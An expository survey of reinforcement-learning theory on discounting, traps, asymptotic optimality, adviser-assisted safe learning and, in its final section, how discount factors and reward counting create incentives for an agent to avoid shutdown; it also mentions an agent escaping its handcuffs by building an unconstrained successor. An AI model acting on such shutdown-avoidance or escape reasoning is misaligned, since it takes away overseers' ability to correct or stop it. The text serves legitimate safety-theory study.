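Exploring such an MDP to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, so an old enough agent could forget everything, relearn the MDP and lose only a small fraction of its value. The Bayes-optimal agent does at least as well on average over the environments it still considers possible. The true environment keeps a positive weight in this average, so the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value there must also tend to 0. If the horizon is bounded, relearning always loses a substantial fraction of the value, and a bad prior can keep the agent from ever correcting its mistake.

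With the weights 1/(k(k+1)), the Bayes-optimal agent succeeds in finite ergodic MDPs, but no deterministic agent is even weakly optimal across all computable environments. The exploration time needed in a finite ergodic MDP depends only on the MDP, so a growing horizon eventually becomes much longer than it. In some computable environments, exploration must last as long as the agent's horizon, however long that horizon becomes.

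A horizon that grows without limit but more slowly than the agent's age partly resolves the conflict. Under the subgeometric weights e^(−√k)/√k, the Bayes-optimal agent is strongly optimal in finite ergodic MDPs, and BayesExp is weakly optimal in all computable environments. But these are two different agents, and the Bayes-optimal one still fails in the larger class. The table shows what can be achieved under each kind of discounting.

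| Discount | Environments | Agent | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed γ below 1 | Bandits | Bayes-optimal | None guaranteed |
| Horizon grows without limit | Finite ergodic MDPs | Bayes-optimal | Strong |
| Any computable | All computable | Bayes-optimal | None |
| Any computable | Deterministic computable | Any without randomisation | Strong is impossible |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | Deterministic computable | Any without randomisation | Weak is impossible |
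| Geometric | Deterministic computable | First fitting model, with bursts | Weak |
| Horizon grows more slowly than age | All computable | BayesExp | Weak |
| Any | All computable | Thompson sampling | In mean |
| Bounded horizon | All computable | Inq | Strong |
| Geometric or faster | Those that meet the grain-of-truth condition | AIQI | Strong, to within ε |
| Unbounded horizon | All computable | Any with randomisation | Strong is an open question |

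## An irreversible first choice

An agent must go through one of two doors. Behind one door it receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and behind the other it always receives 0. It cannot tell the doors apart beforehand, and it cannot come back. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The table gives the expected regret after m steps.

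| Policy | Heaven is on the left | Heaven is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0 | m |
| Go right | m | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | m/2 | m/2 |

A policy that goes left with probability p has regret (1 − p)m in one world and pm in the other. The larger is at least m/2, so every policy has linear regret in at least one world. Leike, who takes the example from Hutter, concludes that no agent can learn to act well in general environments if learning means keeping regret sublinear.

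Patience makes no difference here, because the normalised discounted loss is 1 − p in one world and p in the other, whatever the value of γ. If the agent is 90 per cent sure that heaven is on the left, it should go left, and its expected loss is 0.1.

The loss comes more from the locked doors than from the agent's ignorance. If the doors stayed open, an agent that chose the wrong one would receive 0 once and then switch, so its normalised loss would be 1 − γ, which goes to 0 as γ approaches 1.

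### Defining a trap

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses the patient limit to define which actions are dangerous in a finite MDP. Let Q(s, a, γ) be the highest normalised value the agent can attain from state s if its next action is a. Then

Q⁰(s, a) = the limit, as γ approaches 1, of Q(s, a, γ)

An action is safe in state s if no other action there has a higher Q⁰. Any other action enters a trap, meaning that it loses long-run value. Since the limit of the best normalised value is the best attainable gain, an action is safe exactly when it does not lower the gain the agent can expect to attain.

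A trap doesn't have to eliminate all of the gain. Of the four routes compared earlier, A enters a trap because it lowers the gain from 2 to 1. B, C and D are all safe, although only C is Blackwell-optimal.

Whether an action is "safe" also depends on the alternatives. If the only two paths down a mountain carry a 1 per cent and a 2 per cent chance of a fatal fall, the first counts as safe. In hell every action is safe, because no action can make the agent worse off.

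Taking only safe actions does not guarantee a good result. In the bus-engine problem, every action is safe because the manager can always replace the engine later. But a manager who keeps putting it off earns 0.2 per period instead of 0.5. Kosoy makes the same point with slot machines, where choosing at random is always safe but the average loss per pull never shrinks.

### How patience sorts mistakes

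Suppose a mistake makes the agent lose a reward of 1 at each of the next d steps, after which it earns 1 per step again. The normalised loss is 1 − γ^d.

| γ | 1 step lost | 100 steps lost | 10,000 steps lost | Trap with reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.999999 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |

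The loss from any finite delay tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, while the loss from the trap stays the same. Kosoy estimates that, in general, the loss from mistakes that do not enter a trap is at most about (1 − γ) times a number closely related to the bias span.

At any particular γ below one, however, the agent values a trap and a long enough delay almost equally. With γ = 0.99, losing the next 10,000 steps of reward is practically as bad as losing all future reward, so the agent would give up almost as much reward to avoid the delay as to avoid the trap.

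An impatient agent may also enter a trap knowingly, as in the choice between one immediate reward and an endless stream of smaller ones. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step for ever is worth 10, so the agent gives it up for any immediate reward above 10.

The temptation remains even if rewards are limited to at most 1, because the environment can spread the payment over several steps. Suppose one route pays 1/2 per step forever, and another pays 1 per step for n steps and then 0 forever. The agent prefers the second route when γⁿ is below 1/2. The smallest such n is 7 at γ = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 6,932 at 0.9999. After the payments stop, the agent's regret grows by 1/2 per step.

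That agent knew its environment perfectly and chose the best policy for its γ. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) point out in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret if the environment does not allow recovery. A higher γ helps with traps that the agent can foresee, but it does not help an agent that does not know which door to choose.

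### Optimal from inside the trap

Asymptotic optimality depends only on how an agent performs from wherever it has ended up, so avoiding traps does not count in the agent's favour. Behind the wrong door, the agent's value and the best attainable value are both 0, so the gap between them is 0 from the second step onwards. Every policy for the heaven-or-hell problem is therefore asymptotically optimal. Plaut and colleagues object to such criteria because an agent in hell counts as a success under them.

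Asymptotic optimality can also lead an agent into traps. Leike notes that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, since any of them might contain hidden treasure. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the observation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a precise version. It concerns dangers that keep recurring, such as a cliff edge that a robot passes every day, and it makes these assumptions:

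- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities are computable.
- The true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as such rewards do not fill nearly its whole horizon.

The theorem states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed computable plan of k steps would cause the event with probability above some fixed ε.

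If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call "incapacitated". A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an autopilot that cannot crash a plane probably cannot fly one either. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the term "destruction" open. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes.

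#### Why the agent tries everything

The proof is easiest to follow for a one-step plan. Suppose the robot can step off the path at the cliff edge, with a small chance of a fatal fall each time.

1. Suppose the robot passes the edge infinitely often but steps off only finitely many times.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the true one until the robot steps off one more time, and then pays 1 for ever. This environment is computable whenever the true one is.
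3. The robot never takes that extra step, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way. In the second environment its value stays below 1, because there is no heaven in the true one. But the best attainable value is 1 each time it reaches the edge.
4. The gap therefore never closes in the second environment, so the robot is not strongly asymptotically optimal after all.

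A strongly optimal robot must therefore keep stepping off the path for as long as it can. If each attempt is fatal with probability 0.001, the robot has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. By the same argument, the agent cannot keep stopping one step short of completing a longer plan, and the result extends to plans of any length by induction.

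A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, but only for opportunities that make up a positive share of all time steps. Neither theorem restricts the discount function, apart from requiring that its weights have a finite sum, so a more patient agent faces the same problem. Cohen and colleagues add that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, try everything even in environments that do contain a heaven. (They list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, although Leike proved only optimality in mean.)

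The difficulty comes from requiring the agent to do well in *every* computable environment. An agent that meets this requirement cannot ignore an environment in which the next fall leads to permanent bliss, however improbable that environment is. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

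### Agents that stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI can decide that an experiment is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this decision reasonable given their theorem.

They illustrate it with an agent whose γ is 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the reward staying 0 forever and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each step i = 0, 1, 2, ….

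At step 0 the uncertain action has a 1/4 chance of paying already. Trying it once and returning to the sure 1/2 if it fails has a normalised value of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

which is more than 0.5, so the agent explores. Suppose it tries again at step 100 and still receives 0. The probability that the action will never pay is now 102/103, and one more trial is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 = 0.455

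The agent therefore takes the sure 1/2 forever, even if the other action begins to yield reward at step 150. A more patient agent takes longer to give up. The same calculation rules out further trials after a failure at step 9 or later when γ = 0.9, and at step 999 or later when γ = 0.999.

The agent's prior determines when it stops and what it has missed by then. Leike and Hutter constructed an extreme case, the *dogmatic prior*, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). It can be built around any computable policy, however bad. For every environment, the prior includes a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows this policy but gives reward 0 for ever once the agent deviates. The copies have total weight 1 − ε, and the ordinary environments share the remaining ε.

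As long as the agent follows the policy, its observations fit each environment and that environment's copy equally well, so it never learns that the threat is empty. Deviating is worth at most ε. If the agent expects the policy to yield more than ε, following it is the only Bayes-optimal choice.

Leike gives the example of an agent that earns 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If the chosen policy gets only every third bit right, its average reward is 1/3, while random guessing would earn 1/2. With ε = 0.01, the agent still follows the policy. An agent that cared only about the next reward would perform better than this farsighted one. It would learn to predict correctly because no threat about later rewards could deter it.

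According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a good exploration method such as Thompson sampling can alleviate the problem. But an agent that explores enough to overcome every prior must try everything, including actions that might destroy it. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that a plain Bayes-optimal agent's prior may equally well lead it into traps or away from them.

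An agent can also do without a prior and plan for the worst case. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can treat some possibilities as having no known odds, though only for simple one-state problems. It chooses the option with the highest expected value in the worst of those possibilities, and in their tests it had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents. In the heaven-or-hell problem, an agent following this rule would toss a coin, which guarantees an expected reward of 1/2 per step. But if the choice were between a sure 0.01 per step and a single door that might lead to heaven or hell, it would always take the 0.01.

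### Mistakes that become cheap to undo

Asymptotic optimality is a much more useful guarantee if the environment allows recovery. Leike's *recoverability* condition compares two agents at step t, one that has followed the optimal policy from the start and one that has followed some other policy. From step t on, both act optimally. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected values from step t tends to 0 as t grows, even for the policy that makes this difference largest.

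Leike proves that an agent has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there and its discount function meets the following conditions:

- Every step has a positive weight, so the agent does not ignore any rewards.
- The weights never increase.
- The horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

The theorem states that the regret after m steps, divided by m, tends to 0, but not how fast.

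If past mistakes hardly affect the attainable value, an agent that does nearly as well as it can from its own position also does nearly as well from step t on as a rival that never made them. It remains to turn this statement about discounted future rewards into one about total reward. Suppose that from step t₀ onwards the agent's normalised discounted shortfall against the rival is always below ε. Leike shows that its total shortfall over m steps is then at most about

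t₀ + ε(m − t₀) + H(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

where H is the effective horizon at step m, with a fraction ε of the remaining weight left out. Dividing by m makes the first term vanish, and the last one vanishes too if the horizon grows more slowly than age.

For example, with the subgeometric weights e^(−√k)/√k, ε = 0.01, t₀ = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000, H is about 9,200 and the bound is about 29,300, or 0.03 per step. (Leike's approximate formula for H omits a factor of 2, which does not affect the theorem.) With the weights 1/(k(k+1)) instead, H is 99 million and the bound is useless.

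#### Why a fixed γ is a poor fit

Under geometric discounting, the horizon easily meets the theorem's conditions, but few environments count as recoverable. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step, another gives 0, and the agent can always walk between them in 100 steps. The table shows how much of the attainable value an agent loses if it is in the zero-reward room at a given age.

| Age | γ = 0.99 | e^(−√k)/√k | 1/(k(k+1)) |
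|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 98% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 4.9% | 0.01% |
| 100,000,000 | 63% | 0.5% | 0.0001% |
| Recoverable? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Horizon grows more slowly than age? | Yes | Yes | No |

With γ fixed at 0.99, the walk back loses the same 63 per cent of value at every age. The environment would be recoverable only if the walk kept getting shorter as the agent aged. The subgeometric weights are the only ones in the table that meet both requirements. Their horizon grows without limit, so the loss from any fixed delay eventually becomes negligible.

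Leike shows that when the horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating MDP with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent can only partly observe the state. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in all these environments under subgeometric discounting.

The bus engine example shows that the theorem can fail under a fixed γ even without traps. At γ = 0.5, the optimal policy never replaces a worn engine, and even a manager who knows the problem perfectly has linear regret. The problem is not recoverable at this γ because the optimal policy leaves the manager with a worn engine, which has a normalised value of 0.2, while another policy could leave a fresh engine with a value of 0.73, and this difference does not shrink with time. Under the subgeometric weights, the horizon soon becomes long enough to make replacement worthwhile.

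The converse of the theorem is false. Leike considers two slot machines, one that always pays 0 and one that always pays 1, and a player who pulls the worse machine only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Over the first million pulls, the player earns only 20 less than the maximum. But at each bad pull, the player's normalised value is at least 1 − γ below the best attainable, so the player is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

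#### When recovery is impossible

No discount function makes the heaven-or-hell problem recoverable, because the difference between the two doors is 1 at every age. Plaut and colleagues argue that recoverability is a poor assumption for high-stakes uses of AI, since a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Cohen and colleagues compare this assumption with the common one that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm designed for the wrong kind of noise often performs only slightly worse, but one designed for recoverable problems may fail catastrophically when recovery is impossible.

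An agent can do better if it has more information or more options. Yu and Heidt's learning methods for multichain MDPs require advance knowledge of which states can follow each action. In the heaven-or-hell problem, an agent with this knowledge would know that its choice is final, but not which door to take. Some researchers give the agent the exact safety constraints or a policy known to be safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies bandits in which one action can do irreparable damage and the agent may abstain. Its cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret without outside help when the situations the agent faces come from a fixed distribution.

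An agent at the two doors has no such knowledge and cannot abstain. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that in fully general environments an agent cannot guarantee its own safety and needs outside guidance, such as an adviser who already knows which door is safe.

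## Asking an adviser before a risky action

The heaven-or-hell problem is hard because one policy has to do well in both worlds, though neither is hard by itself. Learning theorists therefore study sets of possible environments. A set is *learnable* in the patient limit if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose normalised regret tends to 0 in every environment in the set as γ approaches 1.

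The policy may change with γ, which matters when there are traps. If a fixed policy has some chance of entering a trap, its loss does not vanish as γ approaches 1. Using a different policy for each γ can do better if that chance shrinks as γ rises.

Sets of bandits and sets of finite communicating MDPs are learnable, because the loss from a fixed amount of exploration vanishes as the discount factor approaches one. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) describes an algorithm whose undiscounted regret over T steps grows only as log T, with the best possible constant for each MDP.

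Sets of environments with traps are generally not learnable, as the two doors show. But a set with a single environment is learnable however many traps it contains, because the agent can know in advance where they are. An adviser can also make an unlearnable set learnable.

### Handing over uncertain actions

In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent has one extra action, which is to let an adviser choose. The adviser's choice affects the environment just as the agent's own would, and the agent sees both the choice and the state that follows.

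The agent knows the rewards and starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each hypothesis specifies the transition probabilities of an MDP and the probability that the adviser takes each action in each state. The adviser must satisfy two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that enters a trap.
- It takes some Blackwell-optimal action with probability greater than a fixed number ε.

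Both conditions must hold under every hypothesis on the list. If a hypothesis is true and gives the adviser any chance of taking an action, that action is therefore safe. The agent uses this fact as follows:

1. It starts with equal belief in all N hypotheses and divides time into intervals of m steps.
2. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts a Blackwell-optimal policy for it.
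3. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action in the current state under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent acts. Otherwise it delegates.
4. After each step, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action it knows to be safe until the interval ends, and delegates to the adviser if it knows of none.

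Suppose the agent at the two doors considers two hypotheses. In the first, heaven is on the left and the adviser goes left. In the second, heaven is on the right and the adviser goes right. If the agent draws the first hypothesis, it delegates to the adviser, because the adviser would never go left under the second. The agent loses nothing by this, since the adviser walks through the correct door.

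In longer problems, delegation becomes rare because the agent learns from each delegation. When the agent delegates an action, the adviser takes that action with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent is following, and with probability zero under some other hypothesis. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least η, so the adviser's choice is informative. Kosoy shows that each delegation removes uncertainty of order ηε on average. The agent starts with uncertainty ln N, so the expected number of delegations is of order ln N/(ηε).

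The agent discards unlikely hypotheses because, if it kept them all, one with a probability of one in a billion could force it to delegate, and it would learn almost nothing from the answer. But discarding hypotheses is a calculated risk, because the agent may drop the true one and then enter a trap.

### Regret and the number of delegations

Kosoy bounds the normalised regret, averaged over the hypotheses, by the sum of four terms. In the table, c measures how bad a recoverable mistake can be. The last column uses 1−γ = 0.0001, η = 0.1 and m = 10, and omits every factor that does not depend on γ, η or m.

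| Source of regret | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | ηN | 0.1 |
| Changing plans between intervals | c/m | 0.1 |
| Following the wrong hypothesis | √((1−γ) · m · ln N/η) | 0.1 |
| Letting the adviser act | (1−γ) · m · ln N/(η²ε) | 0.1 |

Raising η reduces the last two terms but makes it more likely that the agent discards the truth. With longer intervals, the agent changes plans less often but spends more time on a wrong one. All four terms shrink at the same rate if η falls as (1−γ)^(1/4) and m grows as (1−γ)^(−1/4). The regret is then of order (1−γ)^(1/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1−γ)^(−1/4).

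Ignoring constants, that is a regret of 0.1 and 10 delegations at 1−γ = 0.0001, and a regret of 0.01 and 100 delegations at 1−γ = 10⁻⁸. The number of delegations rises, but it falls as a share of the horizon, from one step in a thousand to one in a million. (The bound on delegations is probabilistic. There is a chance, itself of order (1−γ)^(1/4), that it fails.)

The constants in the regret bound are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and c = 1, they contribute a factor of about 86, even if the one constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified is only 1. Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until the horizon 1/(1−γ) reaches about 55 million steps. Guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 takes about 550 billion steps. These figures come from a worst-case proof, and the algorithm may do much better in practice.

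γ must also exceed the Blackwell threshold of every hypothesis on the list, because the agent follows Blackwell-optimal policies but is judged by its discounted value. If one hypothesis is the 21-state staircase, for example, γ has to be above about 0.999999, even if the true environment is much simpler.

The parameters η and m tune the algorithm to a single γ. An agent set up for γ = 0.9999 accepts a risk of discarding the true hypothesis that is reasonable for a horizon of 10,000 steps. If it runs for much longer, its chance of having entered a trap does not shrink to suit the longer horizon. The guarantee therefore applies to a family of agents, one for each γ, as in the definition of learnability, and not to a single agent that becomes more careful over time.

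### How good the adviser has to be

The second condition on the adviser is weak. The agent still approaches the best attainable value if the adviser takes a Blackwell-optimal action only one time in ten. On a bandit, where every action is safe, even an adviser who picks at random qualifies.

According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy's previous version of the theory had a stricter requirement, that the optimal action be the adviser's most likely choice.

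The condition on traps is much harder to satisfy. Suppose a gas leak has a 1 per cent chance of destroying a building at each step until someone closes a valve. Waiting one step lowers the best attainable gain by 1 per cent, so by Kosoy's definition waiting enters a trap, and an adviser who waits even once violates the condition. In a world with such dangers, a qualified adviser must already know the best response to each one and act on it at once.

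One could require only that the adviser avoid what it *believes* to be traps. The agent would then do as well as possible according to the adviser's beliefs, so the adviser might consider it worth building. But the agent would share any mistaken beliefs the adviser has about what is safe.

The hypotheses must also include the true environment paired with a correct description of the adviser. People's behaviour is hard to describe exactly, and a list of hypotheses long enough to include a good description might be too long to use. The regret bound grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, and the agent has to update its belief in every hypothesis at every step.

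### Learning from an adviser in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues remove the list of hypotheses. Their agent acts for T steps without discounting, and letting T grow takes the place of letting the discount factor approach one. There can be infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same one twice. At each step it can ask the adviser, whom they call a mentor, what to do in the current state.

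Regret here is the adviser's expected total reward minus the agent's, where both start in the same state and each continues from the states its own actions lead to. If the adviser would have gone to heaven and the agent goes to hell, regret grows at every later step. The aim is for both regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than T.

The agent relies on *local generalisation* instead of a prior. Each state is a point in n-dimensional space, and the harm from copying what the adviser would do in a nearby state is at most a constant L times the distance between the two states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on X-rays, which probably indicate similar risks of cancer. The agent must also know a class of policies of limited complexity that includes the adviser's policy. With one sensor reading, for instance, the class could be all policies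 of the form "stop if the reading is above some cut-off".

Both a limited policy class and local generalisation are needed. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that if the policy class is unrestricted, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the adviser never would.

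#### Three reductions

The proof starts from an ordinary prediction problem and turns it into the full problem in three steps. The figures below are for one-dimensional states (n = 1) and T = 100 million, and omit constants and logarithms.

1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** If an agent saw the adviser's action after every step, standard algorithms would predict it with very few errors. Suppose the agent instead asks at random on 1 million of the 100 million steps, and learns only from those. It then makes about 100 times as many errors, or about 100 in total.
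2. **From prediction to avoiding catastrophe.** The agent acts on its prediction only if it has already seen the adviser take the same action in a state within distance 0.0001. Otherwise it asks and copies the answer. A wrong prediction now adds at most about 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, so 100 of them add at most 0.01.
3. **From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** Apply the previous result to the chance that the agent's next state differs from the one the adviser's action would have produced. Over the whole run, these chances add up to at most about 0.01. With probability 0.99, the agent's path is then as good as the adviser's. In the remaining cases it may lose everything, which costs at most T. The expected regret is about 0.01 × T, or 1 million.

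The agent therefore asks on about 1 per cent of steps and loses about 1 per cent of the reward. In general, regret and questions are both of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The last reduction explains why the agent must be so careful about catastrophe. The *total* added risk must tend to zero. It is not enough for the average risk per step to tend to zero, because a risk of 0.0001 per step would still ruin almost every run of 100 million steps. The agent meets this requirement by setting a stricter standard of familiarity when T is larger.

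#### Comparing the two guarantees

If we match T with 1/(1−γ), the average regret for n = 1 shrinks at the same rate as Kosoy's, as the fourth root of the horizon. The number of questions does not. Over 10,000 steps, Kosoy's agent delegates about 10 times and the agent of Plaut and colleagues asks about 1,000 times, again without constants. With more dimensions both of the latter's rates get worse:

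| Dimensions | Steps for an average regret of 0.1 | Steps for an average regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| 5 | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 10²² | 10⁴⁴ |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee is useful only if a few numbers can summarise what matters about a state. Plaut and colleagues attribute the exponent to the number of questions needed to cover an n-dimensional space, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce it.

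Kosoy's agent learns to act optimally with the help of a mediocre but safe adviser, while the agent of Plaut and colleagues never observes rewards and only learns to match its adviser. An adviser who dawdles at the gas leak violates Kosoy's condition, so Kosoy's agent has no guarantee. Plaut and colleagues allow such an adviser, but their agent may learn to dawdle too.

Their agent needs a perfect measure of how far the current state is from the states it has asked about, though it does not have to know L or the coordinates themselves. If it mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one, it will act when it should have asked. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an unsolved problem. Plaut writes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied it widely for tasks such as image classification, but less for agents.

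### Pessimism about anything new

Ebtekar and Cohen drop both the finite list and the measure of distance. Their "Golden Handcuffs" agent has a fixed γ and a prior over all computable environments. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large.

After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects more of them as long as nothing new happens. In a novel situation, it cannot rule out receiving a reward of −L forever, and this possibility lowers the value it predicts. Whenever the best predicted value is −1 or less, an adviser takes over. Advisers also take over at random times, for about one planning horizon, so the agent can learn from their actions.

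The main safety result concerns events that a short computer program can recognise. If the shortest such program has K bits and L is at least 2^(K+C), for some constant C, the agent's own planning never triggers the event before an adviser has done so. Each extra bit in the program doubles the L required. A larger L makes the agent more cautious. The bound on how often it calls an adviser for safety grows in proportion to L/(1−γ), so the agent may need more help as γ approaches one.

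The agent also learns to do about as well as the best adviser, or better, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Like asymptotic optimality, this comparison starts from wherever the agent has ended up, so only the safety result protects it from traps. The random handovers become rare very slowly. With the theorem's schedule and γ = 0.99, advisers are still in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps, and about 4 per cent after a trillion.

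Nobody can run this agent, because its prior is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that it treats good surprises like bad ones. If an achievement is simple to describe and no adviser has managed it, the agent may never attempt it. They warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which an adviser could be unable to stop.

### Learning safely without an adviser

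An adviser may be unavailable or too expensive. The cautious bandit algorithm in *Learning When Not to Learn* doesn't need one because the agent can always abstain for a reward of 0. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation and that rewards change gradually with distance from it. It experiments only within a distance of ln T, where the possible losses are tolerable, and stops acting in any small region where the results are clearly bad. In n dimensions, its regret is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors and the reward it forgoes by abstaining farther out.

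Some caution of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. But the model has no true traps, since any single loss, however large, becomes negligible when T is large enough. The loss from a true trap, such as the wrong door, grows with T.

Kosoy has sketched an approach for problems with true traps, the *expanding safety envelope*. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that are safe if it is true, including at least one Blackwell-optimal action in every state. The agent then proceeds in rounds:

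1. It acts at random, using only actions that are on the list of every remaining hypothesis.
2. It eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting, and learns how its permitted actions work there.
3. It rules out the hypotheses that do not fit. Some further actions may now be on every remaining list, and the agent adds them to those it may use.

Suppose a robot would earn more on the far side of a frozen lake but does not know whether the ice will hold. Walking onto thin ice is a trap, but dropping stones from the bank is safe whether the ice is thick or thin. The robot drops stones until it knows how thick the ice is, and crosses only if it is thick enough. This set of two environments is learnable even though it contains a trap. The method fails immediately in the two-door example because no action is safe in both environments.

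The approach is attractive partly for computational reasons. Checking whether an arbitrary set of hypotheses with traps is learnable is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. But checking whether a safety envelope will expand far enough takes only polynomial time in the numbers of states and hypotheses.

Kosoy suggests the same treatment for mistakes that are reversible but lose a lot of reward, which look like traps to an agent with a short horizon. Existing regret bounds often depend on the worst mistake the agent could make, even if the agent could easily avoid it. An agent that was optimistic about experiments that risk little reward and pessimistic about those that risk a lot might learn from much less data. The sketch does not include a regret bound, and it leaves open how to choose the hypotheses when no envelope covers them all.

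## Patience and the incentive to avoid shutdown

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step while it is running and 0 for ever after someone switches it off. Its operator is about to switch it off at the end of the current step, but the agent can prevent this by paying a one-time cost c now. If it pays, it gains all the rewards from the next step onwards, which are worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ)

The agent should therefore give up c units of reward to avoid shutdown if c is below 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. An agent that maximises average reward should give up any finite amount, because shutdown is a trap that reduces its average reward from 1 to 0.

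The agent will give up less reward to avoid shutdown if it would soon stop anyway. With a 1 per cent chance of breaking down after every step, staying on is worth γ/(1 − 0.99γ), which never exceeds 100. If the agent can only postpone the shutdown by 100 steps, the delay is also worth at most 100, and an agent that maximises average reward has no reason to give up anything for it, because its gain is 0 with or without the delay.

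If the agent received a reward of −1 per step while running, it would give up the same amounts of reward to get itself switched off. A higher γ increases the amount it would give up in both cases, but the rewards determine whether it seeks or avoids shutdown.

### Counting reward functions

How many reward functions favour staying on? Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study this by fixing the environment and varying the rewards. Consider an agent that makes one choice at the start:

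- "Off" leads to a shutdown state, which it can never leave.
- "On" leads to a junction. From there it enters one of three rooms, X, Y or Z, and stays in that room for ever.

Each state has its own reward. The agent maximises average reward, which depends only on where it ends up, so it chooses shutdown only if the shutdown state has a higher reward than all three rooms. If the four rewards are different, shutdown has the highest in exactly a quarter of the ways to assign them to the states. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of any room makes staying on best. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one arrangement in a hundred.

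Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for finite MDPs. If the rewards of any reward function are rearranged among the states in every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour avoiding a given terminal state as favour ending up in it. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of endings possible. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, even though most of them do not resemble the game's score.

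At lower discount factors, the reward at the junction matters too. The agent then chooses shutdown if

shutdown reward > (1−γ) × junction reward + γ × best room's reward

The table covers all 120 ways of assigning the rewards 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the shutdown state, the junction and the three rooms.

| γ | Arrangements that favour shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 25% |
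| Average reward | 25% |

An impatient agent mainly compares the shutdown state with the junction, and each has the higher reward half the time. A patient agent compares the shutdown state with the best of three rooms.

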